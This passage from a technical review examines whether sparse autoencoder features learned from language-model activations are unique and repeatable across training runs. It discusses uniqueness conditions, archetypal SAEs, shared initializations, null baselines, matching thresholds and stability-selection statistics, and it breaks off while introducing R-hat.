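The uniqueness theorem that Song and colleagues adapt rules out arbitrary axes by assumption. It requires the spark condition, which means that two different codes with at most k active features never produce the same activation.

The condition holds only when every set of 2k features is linearly independent, and it always holds in that case, so the activations need at least 2k dimensions. The TopK SAEs that Lim and colleagues trained with k = 256 on 512-dimensional activations are at this limit. The compass dictionary fails the condition because north and south cancel out. The synthetic dictionary with 20 features in a plane also fails it, since any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a unique answer for that experiment, even though the data were exact sparse sums.

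The theorem requires exact sparsity, perfect reconstruction, and an enormous amount of data. A TopK SAE meets only the first requirement, which it satisfies by construction.

Whether trained dictionaries satisfy the spark condition is unknown, because there are far too many sets of features to check. Song and colleagues argue that training encourages it through the property E(Af) = f, introduced earlier. Suppose reconstruction were perfect, so that Af = x for every activation x and its code f = E(x). Then

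$$E(Af)=E(x)=f$$

Even perfect reconstruction would not guarantee the spark condition, because reconstruction involves only the codes that the encoder produces, while the condition concerns every possible sparse code.

The condition is also binary. Two directions 179° apart are linearly independent and so satisfy it, but a tiny error in the activation can cause a large change in their coefficients. Trained SAEs often contain such nearly opposite directions, so a useful condition has to measure how close the features are to being interchangeable.

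### One dictionary with two sets of codes

The proof by Nelson and colleagues that a fixed dictionary can leave the codes ambiguous puts four features in one plane: two perpendicular directions e₁ and e₂, and two that lie between them. With the in-between pair at d₃ = (0.89, 0.45) and d₄ = (0.45, 0.89), for example,

$$e_1+e_2\;=\;0.75\,d_3+0.75\,d_4$$

One encoder can use the first pair and another the second, producing identical reconstructions with no active features in common. Matching decoder directions would give a perfect score despite this disagreement.

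The classical safeguard is the restricted isometry property. It requires that combining features roughly preserve the size of the code,

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2\le\lVert Dz\rVert^2\le(1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for every sparse code z, with δ small. Checking every combination is impossible, so Nelson and colleagues require this only for sets of features that the data actually activate, taking the active features of two inputs together. They estimate how far a set S of features departs from the ideal with

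$$\mathcal R(S)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(G_S^2)}{|S|}-1$$

where G_S holds the cosines between all pairs of features in S. This is the sum of a feature's squared cosines with the others in the set, averaged over the set. It is 0 if all the features are perpendicular and about 1.3 for the four features above.

They prove that if two SAEs satisfy the relaxed condition and reconstruct well, their dictionaries and codes must be nearly the same, apart from order and sign. The proof also assumes that features occur in varied combinations and with varied strengths. While formalizing the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, they found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak and replaced it. The guarantee becomes exact only as the reconstruction error approaches zero.

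They then trained SAEs with 4,096 features, 40 of them active per token, on Pythia 160M. AbsTopK allows negative coefficients, iSAE adds a penalty on R, and iSAE-ME also computes its codes in several steps. Code overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either. The last column gives the same overlap for codes computed by a separate sparse-coding algorithm instead of the SAE's encoder.

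| SAE | Reconstruction error | R | Dictionary cosine | Code overlap | Overlap with separate algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

For TopK, an overlap of 0.40 means that two runs share only about 23 of their 40 active features on a typical token, despite an average dictionary cosine of 0.81. Some of this disagreement must come from features that have no good match, so the overlap does not measure only the ambiguity in the theorem.

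The comparison between AbsTopK and iSAE better isolates the effect of the penalty, which lowered R from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the 0.10 expected for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions. The dictionaries agreed slightly less across restarts, but the codes from the separate algorithm agreed more, as the theory predicts. The SAE's own codes agreed less, so the penalty did not help its encoder.

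A more powerful encoder, iSAE-ME, did not solve this problem on real activations. On synthetic data with random true directions, its codes were almost identical between runs, with an overlap of 0.997. On Pythia, it had the lowest reconstruction error of the four but the lowest code overlap. Nelson and colleagues suspect the remaining obstacle is optimization. If so, better training could make some of these codes repeatable without changing the data or the sparse-sum assumption.

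## When restarts agree and the features still cannot be trusted

Agreement between restarts is evidence about the data only if the runs could have ended differently. Agreement means little if every run started with the same dictionary, or if the agreement score is high even for unrelated features. Runs that start far apart can still converge on the same mistake.

### Runs that start with the same dictionary

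A decoder direction in an ordinary SAE can point anywhere. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to make SAEs more repeatable by tying each direction to the data. Their dictionary is

$$D=WC+\Lambda$$

where the rows of D are the features and the rows of C are k-means centers of the activations. Each row of W holds non-negative weights that add up to one, so WC consists of weighted averages of the centers. Λ lets each feature move a limited distance from its average. Training changes W and Λ but leaves C fixed. On the vision model DINOv2, the average cosine between matched features from different runs was 0.93 for this design and 0.54 for a TopK SAE, and both explained about 89% of the variance.

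Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, traced this agreement to the starting point. The published code initializes W as the identity matrix, which puts each feature exactly on one of the centers. Every run uses the same centers, so all the dictionaries start out identical. The encoders start differently, but they affect the dictionary only through training.

Brzozowski and Chung call runs stable if they agree at the end of training. They reserve "stabilization" for runs that start from different dictionaries and move closer together as they train. To check for it, they plot the distance between runs throughout training. Their distance is one minus the cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour in the other run, averaged over all features.

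Brzozowski and Chung applied this check to SAEs with 4,096 features on Pythia 160M. Runs of ordinary TopK SAEs began far apart and ended at a distance of about 0.17 after 50 million tokens. Runs of archetypal SAEs with their usual initialization stayed at a distance of about zero throughout. When W and Λ were randomized for each run, the archetypal SAEs began 0.88 apart and ended about 0.35 apart. The archetypal constraint therefore did not bring the runs together any better than ordinary training did.

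In a second experiment, they gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same k-means start. Here they used one-to-one matching to measure distance.

| SAE | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: variance explained | Pythia: distance | Pythia: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.43 | 57% | 0.20 | 94% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.24 | 54% | 0.17 | 76% |
| TopK, shared start | 0.07 | 57% | 0.11 | 91% |

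The ordinary SAE with the shared start agreed best, so the archetypal constraint was not needed for high agreement. The table also shows that an identical start can still lead to different results. In this experiment, the archetypal runs drifted further apart than the unconstrained ones.

This is strong evidence that the published agreement does not demonstrate convergence. The evidence that the constraint slows convergence is weaker, because it comes from one layer of one language model at default settings. Archetypal SAEs also reconstructed that layer much worse than TopK SAEs did, so they may have been poorly optimized. Neither experiment computed separate k-means centers for each run. Doing so would show whether a k-means start helps because it is a good start or only because every run shares it.

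The critique also concerns only stability. Fel and colleagues tested recovery separately, on 12 sets of four-object image collages. The dictionary had one feature for each of the 9 to 20 possible objects, and the score was how accurately the best single feature detected an object. With DINOv2, archetypal SAEs with the Λ term scored 94% and TopK SAEs 81%. That result does not depend on agreement between runs, and Brzozowski and Chung leave open whether the design has benefits other than stability.

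Shared initializations matter for other SAEs too, because training may leave features close to where they began. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tracked an SAE whose explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, when most of its decoder directions had hardly turned. Its final explained variance was 0.86. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach et al., 2025) trained pairs of SAEs on two different text collections. When two ordered SAEs (described below) shared a seed, their average cosine was 0.8 despite the different data, probably because many of the later features barely moved.

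### When unrelated features look alike

Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors as seen from the origin. If the average activation μ is far from the origin, all the k-means centers contain it and point in roughly the same direction. Suppose two centers are μ + a and μ + b, where a and b are perpendicular to μ, have length r, and have a cosine of c with each other. Then

$$\cos(\mu+a,\;\mu+b)=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+c\,r^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+r^2}$$

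Unrelated centers have a nonzero cosine even though c is zero. Brzozowski and Chung found an average cosine between centers of 0.36 on Pythia and 0.30 on DINOv2. Subtracting the average activation first brought both figures to about zero.

Under the formula, a cosine of 0.36 between unrelated centers means that μ is about three quarters as long as r. Two centers with a real similarity of only 0.53 would then have a cosine of 0.70 and pass the usual cut-off. The inflation is largest for unrelated pairs and disappears for identical ones, so it narrows the gap between good and bad matches.

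It is unclear whether this affected the published archetypal scores. Fel and colleagues write that they standardized the activations, which includes subtracting the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or software library. Their argument about identical starts holds either way, because they subtracted the mean in their own experiments. Analysts can check any dictionary for the problem by computing the average cosine between randomly chosen features. If that average is well above zero, the null reference for matched features has to be higher too.

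### The same mistake in every run

Every run can make the same error even when the starts are independent and the score is sound. The simplest example is principal component analysis (PCA), whose runs normally agree perfectly.

Suppose the data are sums of two features whose directions are 60° apart and whose strengths vary independently with equal variance. PCA requires perpendicular axes. Its first axis, the direction of greatest variance, lies midway between the two features, 30° from each, and its second axis is 60° from both. Every run finds these same axes, so the average cosine between runs is 1 and more restarts would not reveal the error. The average cosine between the axes and the true features is only 0.68.

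Fel and colleagues found a similar case. Convex NMF, which builds its components from averages of data points, was the most repeatable method they compared on DINOv2, with an average cosine of 0.93 between runs. In the collage test, which used much smaller dictionaries, it scored only 76%. Always answering that an object is absent would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the number of objects.

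SAEs can share errors as well. Wang and colleagues generated data from 100 known directions in 80 dimensions, with five active in each data point, and trained ordinary SAEs from ten seeds. The SAEs had an average cosine of 0.57 with one another but only 0.48 with the true directions. If the runs' errors were independent, we would expect the opposite. Let t be a true direction, and let two runs each learn a feature with a cosine of c to it:

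$$u=ct+e,\qquad v=ct+e',\qquad \langle u,v\rangle=c^2+\langle e,e'\rangle$$

Independent errors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the last term is close to zero. If c were 0.48 for every feature, the cosine between runs would be about 0.23. Even if some features were much more accurate than others, the average cosine between runs could not exceed 0.48. The observed 0.57 suggests that the runs made some of the same errors, as LDA runs did on simulated text.

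One error that restarts are likely to share is a bias toward common features. Korznikov and colleagues simulated 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions, with some far more frequent than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Restarts with this bias could agree about the common features while all missing the rare ones, so agreement would not show that a dictionary was complete.

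Feature absorption may be another shared error, because the training objective rewards it. Suppose the activation for "lion" is p + q, where p is the direction for words beginning with L and q is specific to lions. An SAE can reconstruct it with one feature for each direction, or with a single feature along p + q while the L feature stays off. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second needs only one active feature. If p and q are perpendicular and have length one, it also lowers the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41. The objective is the same for every seed, so runs could agree perfectly on an L feature that does not activate on "lion".

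The evidence that absorption recurs in this way is indirect. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, the best feature for inputs beginning with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then improved in the largest dictionaries. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries were allowed as many active features as the largest ones. This suggests that the loss of general features depends on dictionary size and sparsity, which are the same in every restart. A direct test would be to train with several seeds at the same settings and check whether each run's general feature fails on the same words.

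### SAEs and networks with random parts

If agreement between runs is not enough, analysts might look for other signs of quality, such as good explanations or success at editing a model's behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well SAEs do on these measures when some of their parts are random. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions. One kept its random decoder directions fixed, another kept its random encoder fixed, and a "soft-frozen" version could turn its decoder directions only while keeping a cosine of at least 0.8 with where they started.

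The restricted versions often did nearly as well as the full SAE. With one architecture, a single feature detected concepts such as a text's topic or language with 70.2% accuracy when the decoder was frozen and 70.4% when it was trained. With another, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 for explanations and 0.73 for editing facts, while the full SAE scored 0.90 and 0.72. The gap was larger for reconstruction, where the soft-frozen version explained 79% of the variance and the full SAE 85%. Good scores for explanation and editing are therefore weak evidence that training found the right directions.

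These comparisons do not measure agreement between restarts, but geometry gives a good idea of what a restart test would show. Two independent sets of 73,728 uniformly random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions have nearest-neighbour cosines of about 0.09, so frozen decoders from different seeds would clearly fail to match, even though they detect concepts almost as well as trained ones. Soft-frozen decoders would probably fail too. If two features started out perpendicular and each turned as far as allowed towards the same true direction, their cosine would be 0.6², or 0.36. A restart test can therefore expose random directions that the other tests miss, but only if the seeds differ, because frozen decoders with the same seed would match perfectly.

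In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead of the SAE. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained SAEs on the activations, and had another language model explain 100 features from each SAE. Explanations for the random models often scored about as well as those for the trained ones, especially with larger models. Scores fell to roughly chance when the researchers replaced a trained model's word representations with random noise that differed each time a word appeared.

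In later layers, the trained models' features responded to a wider variety of tokens than the random networks' features, which usually responded to one or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that high explanation scores are not sufficient evidence of learned computation, but they explicitly do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

Their main comparison concerns the quality of explanations, so it leaves open whether features of a random network recur across seeds. Some well might. If the representations of words are already sparse sums, x = Dz, then multiplying them by a random matrix M gives

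$$Mx=(MD)z$$

This is still a sparse sum with the same coefficients, so SAEs trained with different seeds could find the same features, and those features could reflect real structure in the text that the network never learned. The method would apply to the activations, but the features would not reveal anything about the network's training.

Recurrence across restarts seems to distinguish trained networks from randomized ones better than feature explanations do, as it did when Gerasimov and colleagues randomized GPT-2. To attribute recurring features to training, an analyst should run the same restart test on a randomized copy of the network and use the result as a baseline.

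### Training changes that raise agreement

A training change can raise agreement between restarts by ruling out some competing solutions, but the remaining solutions are not necessarily better. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* tested a penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs. On Pythia 70M, the penalty raised the share of live features that recurred under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule from under 2% to about 35%.

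Much of this increase comes from a smaller denominator, since the penalty killed about 90% of the features. With 40 active features per token, 16,384 features were alive without the penalty and 1,699 with it. The number of shared features therefore roughly doubled, from at most about 330 to about 600, while the percentage rose more than tenfold. The SAEs without the penalty were also unusually unstable. Fewer than 10% of their live features had a decoder match above 0.7, whereas Lim and colleagues found that 64% of features had matches in both other runs on a Pythia model of the same size.

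The penalty also seemed to make features more useful for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations to push the model's text towards a concept. Steering succeeded in 13.0% of attempts with the penalty, up from 6.3% without it. But these rates cover only features with a valid explanation. All 300 features sampled without the penalty had one, compared with 185 of the 300 sampled with it. Counting the other 115 as failures lowers the rate with the penalty to 8.0%. The study suggests that the penalty works mainly by selecting a smaller dictionary. Comparing its results with those of an ordinary SAE of about 1,700 features would test this.

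Wang and colleagues took a different approach and put the features in a fixed order. Their ordered SAE has to reconstruct each activation from its first ℓ features alone, for many values of ℓ:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{\ell}p(\ell)\,\lVert x-\hat x_{1:\ell}\rVert^2$$

Here x̂₁:ℓ is the reconstruction from the first ℓ features, and p(ℓ) is the weight given to that length. Early features contribute to nearly every term in the sum, so training tends to put the most widely useful features first.

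Order alone does not make features meaningful. In a linear autoencoder with perpendicular directions, ordinary training finds the right subspace but leaves its axes arbitrary, while ordered training always picks the principal components. These axes are repeatable but can miss the true features, as in the 60° example. Wang and colleagues also prove that ordered SAEs can recover a true dictionary exactly, but their proof assumes conditions that already make the dictionary unique apart from harmless changes such as order. Since matching ignores order, the theorem gives no reason to expect higher agreement scores.

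The synthetic data provide better evidence. Ordering raised the average cosine with the true directions from 0.48 to 0.81 and cut the reconstruction error by about 70%. Agreement between runs rose only from 0.57 to 0.66, which is about what independent errors would produce, since 0.81² is 0.66. In this experiment, ordered training found better solutions rather than just making the runs share errors.

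The results on real models were mixed. On Gemma 2 2B, Wang and colleagues compared ordered SAEs with Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design that orders features only in groups. Across restarts, the ordered SAEs agreed more on the early features but less across the whole dictionary. Nobody knows the true features of Gemma, so we can't tell from the agreement scores which design came closer to them.

Changing the training data is a useful further test on real models because it can expose arbitrary results that every restart reproduces. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* reports that SAEs trained on different text collections shared between 26% and 59% of their features. Principal components from the same collections had a median overlap of only 1% and never overlapped by more than 15%. The training runs also need different seeds, because a shared initialization can make features match even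 when the data differ.

Features that recur across datasets can still reflect a bias built into the method. Synthetic data with known features can reveal such a bias, as it did for ordinary SAEs. To test a weight penalty or ordering, an analyst can also train SAEs with and without it on both the real network and a randomized copy, keeping reconstruction quality and the number of live features equal. If it raises agreement between restarts as much on the randomized copy as on the real network, the gain is not evidence that it helps SAEs find what the network learned.

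## Setting a threshold for disagreement

A statement such as "60% of features are stable" depends on two thresholds, and a decision to trust the whole dictionary needs a third. The matching threshold is how similar two components must be to count as the same. The recurrence threshold is the share of other runs in which a component must have a match to count as stable. The acceptance threshold is the share of components that must be stable before an analyst accepts the dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues set the first two at a cosine similarity of 0.7 and 95% of runs and found 52% of GPT-2 features stable, but did not say what percentage would be enough.

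People confuse the cosine similarity between features, the share of runs in which a feature has a match, and the share of a dictionary's features that recur, because all three usually lie between about 0.6 and 0.95. But a value of 0.8 for one does not imply a value of 0.8 for another.

### Where the 0.7 cosine comes from

Gerasimov and colleagues took the value 0.7 from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. In that paper, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used it to identify which features of a larger SAE held information that a smaller one lacked. They added features from a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 features, one at a time, to an SAE with 768 and measured the reconstruction error. Features whose highest cosine similarity to any feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, while those above 0.7 tended to increase it because the smaller SAE already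 represented the same information.

The value was therefore a rule of thumb for predicting redundancy in one family of SAEs. Leask and colleagues used 0.4 instead for the Gemma Scope SAEs, and they chose both values after exploring the data.

Paulo and Belrose had a better reason to use a cutoff in a restart test, because their matched cosines formed two peaks, one for close counterparts and one for nearly unrelated pairs. When few features lie between the peaks, a small change in the threshold reclassifies few features. This justification has to be checked for each new dictionary, because the peaks can move or merge.

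When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, the stable share fell and the unstable share grew for every type of SAE, but the ranking of the types stayed the same. Plain SAEs were always the most stable, and TopK SAEs were nearly identical to BatchTopK SAEs, a variant that limits the number of active features per batch instead of per token. Conclusions about which type is more stable are therefore more reliable than any particular percentage.

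A cosine of 0.7 is also a loose standard geometrically. It corresponds to an angle of about 46°, so one direction accounts for only about half of the other's squared length. A feature can therefore count as recurring in two other runs even if its matches in those runs are perpendicular to each other, because two 46° angles add up to more than 90°. The threshold would have to be about 0.92 to guarantee that two matches of the same feature also match each other at 0.7.

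### What unrelated directions would score

The null reference for a matching threshold is the best cosine that an unrelated dictionary would produce. For random directions, a short calculation gives it. The cosine between a fixed direction and a random one in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, and is close to normally distributed when d is large. The chance that a standard normal value exceeds t falls roughly as exp(−t²/2), so the largest of F such values lies near the point where F·exp(−t²/2) = 1, which is t = √(2 ln F). The best match among F random directions is therefore about

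$$c_{\text{best}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{d}}$$

The approximation gives 0.16 for 16,384 features in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, slightly above the true average of about 0.14. For a single pair, 0.7 is about 19 standard deviations from zero, so random directions will almost never reach it.

Random directions often reach a cosine of 0.7 in small synthetic experiments. Song and colleagues tested recovery of 16 known directions in 8 dimensions. In that space, a random direction has about a 25% chance of a cosine above 0.7 with at least one of 16 others, or about 44% if the comparison ignores sign. A threshold that is safe for a language model can therefore be almost meaningless in a toy model.

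Real dictionaries need an empirical null because their directions are not spread evenly. Two SAEs trained on the same activations both tend to place features where those activations vary most, which raises their match scores even if the individual features don't correspond. A shared offset raises the scores further. If it gives unrelated directions an average cosine of 0.36, as Brzozowski and Chung found for uncentered k-means centers, the expected best match rises from 0.16 to about 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.16 = 0.46.

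Lim and colleagues tested whether crowding alone could make features look stable by randomly rotating one dictionary. No match exceeded 0.7 after the rotation. They labelled the features with the best rotated matches as stable, in the same proportion as in the real data. Crowding predicted these labels no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.501.

The same test is little help in judging whether 0.7 is a good threshold. After a random rotation, each individual direction is equally likely to point anywhere, so the expected number of chance matches is the same as for random directions, and a rotated dictionary is no stricter a baseline than the formula. In the 512 dimensions of Pythia 70M, that expected number is practically zero.

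Lim and colleagues also set a separate threshold for each level of sparsity. They compared features with several randomly chosen others, recorded the highest cosine for each, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these values. With 256 active features per token, the new threshold raised the share of matched features from 1–4% to 13–15%. The sparser dictionaries still had 66–84%, so an unsuitable threshold did not explain the gap.

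A null of this kind should take the best match from as many candidates as the real comparison does. Among random directions in 512 dimensions, the best match to a given direction has an average cosine of about 0.07 with ten candidates and about 0.17 with 8,192. If the real comparison searches 8,192 candidates, a threshold based on the best of ten would count nearly every unrelated feature as a match.

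Harder nulls come from running the whole analysis on data that lack the structure in question. Each one rules out a different explanation for agreement:

| Null reference | What it keeps from the real case | What a clearly higher real score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random or rotated directions | Number of features and dimensions | Chance matches between directions |
| SAEs trained on Gaussian data with the same covariance | The directions in which activations vary most | Agreement due only to the overall shape of the data |
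| SAEs trained on an untrained copy of the network | The architecture and the input text | Agreement that needs nothing the network learned |

For the last two, the analyst must train both SAEs in each comparison on the null data, using different seeds. Li did not do this in the Gaussian control.

An example from clustering shows that the choice of null can change the conclusion. Suppose the points are spread evenly along a line and K = 2. K-means cuts the line in the middle every time, so its instability is zero although there are no clusters. Von Luxburg describes two ways to normalize an instability score. The first shuffles the cluster labels among the points. Two shuffled clusterings agree on only about half the points, so the real result looks very stable by comparison. The second compares the score with the score on structureless data, as described earlier. Evenly spread points on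 the same line also give an instability of zero, so the agreement is no evidence of clusters.

The second kind of null also supports a formal test. The analyst computes the stability of many structureless datasets at each K, then selects the K at which the real data's stability exceeds theirs most significantly. If the difference is not significant at any K, the data give no evidence of clusters. Without a null, the analyst cannot reach that conclusion from stability, which Mourer and colleagues call a severe limitation. However, von Luxburg cautions that normalization often made no difference in practice and that nobody had compared the methods thoroughly.

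### How many runs a recurrence claim needs

Suppose a feature has a true recurrence rate p, the chance that a new run contains a match for it. If N other runs use independent seeds, the number of runs with a match follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of a match in every run is pᴺ. The table shows how often a feature would pass a rule that requires a match in every run.

| True recurrence rate | 2 other runs | 5 other runs | 20 other runs | 59 other runs |
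|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 64% | 33% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 77% | 36% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 95% | 82% | 55% |

Requiring a match in every run is lenient when there are only two other runs. A feature that appears in half of all runs then has a 25% chance of being called stable and a 25% chance of being called unstable. With 59 other runs, a feature that appears in 99% of all runs has a 45% chance of failing the rule. The rule's strictness therefore differs between studies, and adding runs can lower the share of features called stable even if the SAEs are equally good.

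Lim and colleagues used this rule with two other runs and found 64% of features stable in their sparsest setting. The table shows that the same result would occur if every feature had a recurrence rate of 0.80, in which case none would recur in at least 95% of runs. The real features surely vary, but the 64% does not estimate how many reach that threshold, so it is not comparable to the 52% that Gerasimov and colleagues found with 95 comparisons.

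Extra runs mainly make the labels cleaner. If half the features in a dictionary had a rate of 0.95 and half a rate of 0.50, 22% of the features labelled stable using two other runs would come from the less repeatable half. With five, only 4% would, but the rule would also miss 23% of the more repeatable features instead of 10%. When Lim and colleagues compared features with four other runs instead of two, the AUROC of crowding as a predictor rose from 0.812 to 0.857. Cleaner labels would produce such a rise, but the stricter rule also leaves out more of the intermediate features that are hard to classify, which could raise the AUROC too.

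Showing that one feature's rate exceeds 0.95 takes far more runs. A feature with a rate of exactly 0.95 matches in all of 58 comparisons with probability 0.95⁵⁸, or 5.1%, and in all of 59 with probability 4.9%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the analyst therefore needs 59 matches in 59 comparisons, which means training 60 SAEs. If there is one miss, the analyst needs 92 matches in 93 comparisons.

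The stability rule of Gerasimov and colleagues is weaker. It requires a feature to match in at least 91 of 95 runs, which a feature with a true match rate of 0.90 would do about 3% of the time. Establishing a rate above 0.95 would take 94 matches in 95 runs. Their rule is a reasonable way to sort thousands of features, but it doesn't certify each one. Even the stricter standard allows errors across a large dictionary. If all 16,384 features had a true rate of exactly 0.95, about 800 would match in all 59 runs.

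The comparisons also have to come from different runs. Nine SAEs form 36 pairs, but a feature from one run can recur in only eight others.

### A threshold derived from an error rate

Statisticians have a method that derives the recurrence threshold from the number of errors an analyst will tolerate. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, developed it for variable selection, where the analyst has a fixed list of candidate variables, such as genes, and wants to find the few that predict an outcome. The method works as follows:

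1. Draw a random half of the observations.
2. Run an ordinary selection method on it and record which variables it chooses.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. Keep the variables chosen in at least a share π of the half-samples.

If there are p candidates and each run selects q of them on average, the expected number V of false selections satisfies

$$\mathbb E(V)\le\frac{1}{2\pi-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}$$

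for π above one half. With 1,000 candidates and 50 selected per run, the bound is 12.5 false selections at π = 0.6 and 3.1 at π = 0.9. An analyst can also work backwards. Setting π = 0.9 and limiting each run to 28 variables keeps the expected number of false selections below one. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations*, a 2014 paper on the method, advises against setting q too low, because each run needs room to select all the real variables. Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that results changed little for π between 0.6 and 0.9.

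They tested the method on data about vitamin production in 115 bacterial samples, with 4,088 gene measurements each. They scrambled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so that the scrambled genes could have no real connection with vitamin production. The lasso, a standard selection method, included 14 scrambled genes when tuned for prediction. When they ranked genes by how often the lasso selected them, four of the six unscrambled genes stood out clearly. A version that also randomized the lasso's penalties ranked all six above every scrambled gene.

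The error bound requires that the observations are independent, that the selection method is no worse than guessing, and that the irrelevant variables are exchangeable, which roughly means that the method treats them all alike. *Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) removes the last two conditions by splitting the data into pairs of halves that share no observations. Its bound covers variables with a low chance of selection rather than truly irrelevant ones.

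The two halves of each pair must be separate so that their selection probabilities can be multiplied. Suppose a variable has a 5% chance of selection in any half-sample. The chance that it is selected in both halves of a pair is then 0.05², or 0.25%. To be selected in at least 60% of all half-samples, it must be selected in both halves of at least 20% of the pairs. The chance of that is at most 0.25% divided by 20%, or 1.25%, so requiring recurrence cuts the error rate to at most a quarter of that of a single run.

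Restarts do not have this protection, because every run uses the same data. Suppose 5% of samples contain an accidental pattern and every restart on such a sample finds it. The spurious component then passes any recurrence threshold 5% of the time, no matter how many restarts the analyst runs. This can happen with two Gaussian sources in ICA. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) defines the selection probability over randomness in both the data and the procedure, whereas a restart test varies only the procedure.

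Learned dictionaries raise further problems. Each SAE run creates its own features, whereas genes exist before the analysis, so there is no fixed list of p candidates, and whether a feature counts as "selected" depends on the matching threshold. Spurious features are unlikely to be exchangeable, since some lie closer than others to directions in which the activations vary strongly. Tokens from the same document are also not independent. *2D Stability Selection* (2026) extends the method by also adding noise to the data, but it still assumes independent observations and requires the analysis of each half to use only that half.

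An analyst could meet some of these conditions by taking the features of one SAE as the candidate list, then training other SAEs from different seeds on separate halves of a fresh set of documents. The original bound would still be useless, because it was designed for methods that select a few variables from many. If 75% of 16,384 candidates matched in a typical run, q would be 12,288, and the bound at π = 0.9 would allow 11,520 false selections. Shah and Samworth's version does better. Of the features with at most a 5% chance of recurring, the number selected would be at most about 6% of the number that a single run would match. But this only limits how many rarely recurring features the analyst mistakes for common ones, so a feature that recurs because every run makes the same error would still be selected.

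### Cutoffs for clusters and whole solutions

Clustering has published cutoffs for individual clusters. Christian Hennig's guidelines, in R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling*, apply the Jaccard index to the points in two clusters. The software clusters 100 resampled datasets, finds the most similar cluster in each, and averages the scores:

| Average Jaccard index | Hennig's interpretation |
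|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | Highly stable |
| 0.75 or more | Expected of a valid, stable cluster |
| 0.60 to 0.75 | A pattern, but its exact members are doubtful |
| Below 0.60 | Not to be trusted |

In a single run, a cluster counts as "dissolved" if its best score is 0.5 or less. If two clusters score above 0.5 against each other, each contains more than half of the other's points, so no other cluster in the same run can also score above 0.5. A cosine of 0.7 does not guarantee a unique match.

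The average combines how closely a cluster is matched with how often, so it can hide a serious problem. In the earlier example of two groups on a line and three centers, half the runs split the left group and half split the right. Every cluster scores 1 against a run that makes the same split, but at best 0.5 against a run that makes the other. Each cluster's average is therefore 0.75, which just meets Hennig's standard for a valid cluster even though K is wrong. The software also counts how often each cluster dissolves and how often it recovers with a score above 0.75. Here both counts would be half the runs, which reveals the two competing solutions. The guidelines were written for resampled data, so applying them to restarts is an extrapolation. R Documentation also warns that inflexible methods can produce clusters that are stable but not valid.

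The best-known cutoff for whole solutions comes from *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength* (Tibshirani and Walther, 2005), which treats clustering as a prediction problem. The analyst splits the data in two and clusters each half. For each cluster in the test half, the analyst then calculates the share of its pairs of points that the centers from the training half also put together. The prediction strength is the lowest of these shares. According to R Documentation's *Prediction strength for estimating number of clusters*, the recommended choice is the largest number of clusters with a strength above 0.8 or 0.9. A single cluster always has a strength of 1, so the result can be that the data should not be divided.

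If the test uses the lowest share, one unreliable cluster is enough to reject the solution. That is sensible for five clusters but not for 16,384 features, some of which will almost certainly fail. Yu's *Bootstrapping Estimates of Clustering Stability* describes a similar rule, also with a threshold between 0.8 and 0.9. SigProfilerExtractor uses a more tolerant pair of limits, one on the average and one on the worst component.

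None of these values transfers to a dictionary, because they refer to different scores. A more portable approach is to compare the share of features that recur across restarts with the share in a null reference, such as an untrained copy of the network. If 52% of features recur in SAEs of the trained network and 5% in SAEs of the untrained copy, the second share is about a tenth of the first. An analyst could require this ratio to stay below a limit chosen beforehand. The ratio would not identify which features recur because of training, and some of the 5% may reflect real patterns in the text.

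### How the R-hat cutoff changed

A similar test in Bayesian statistics shows what can happen to a conventional threshold. Markov chain Monte Carlo estimates a probability distribution by taking a long random walk through its possible values. Analysts start several walks, or chains, from different points and check whether they end up describing the same distribution. The usual check is R-hat:

$$\hat R=\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{var}}^{+}}{W}}$$

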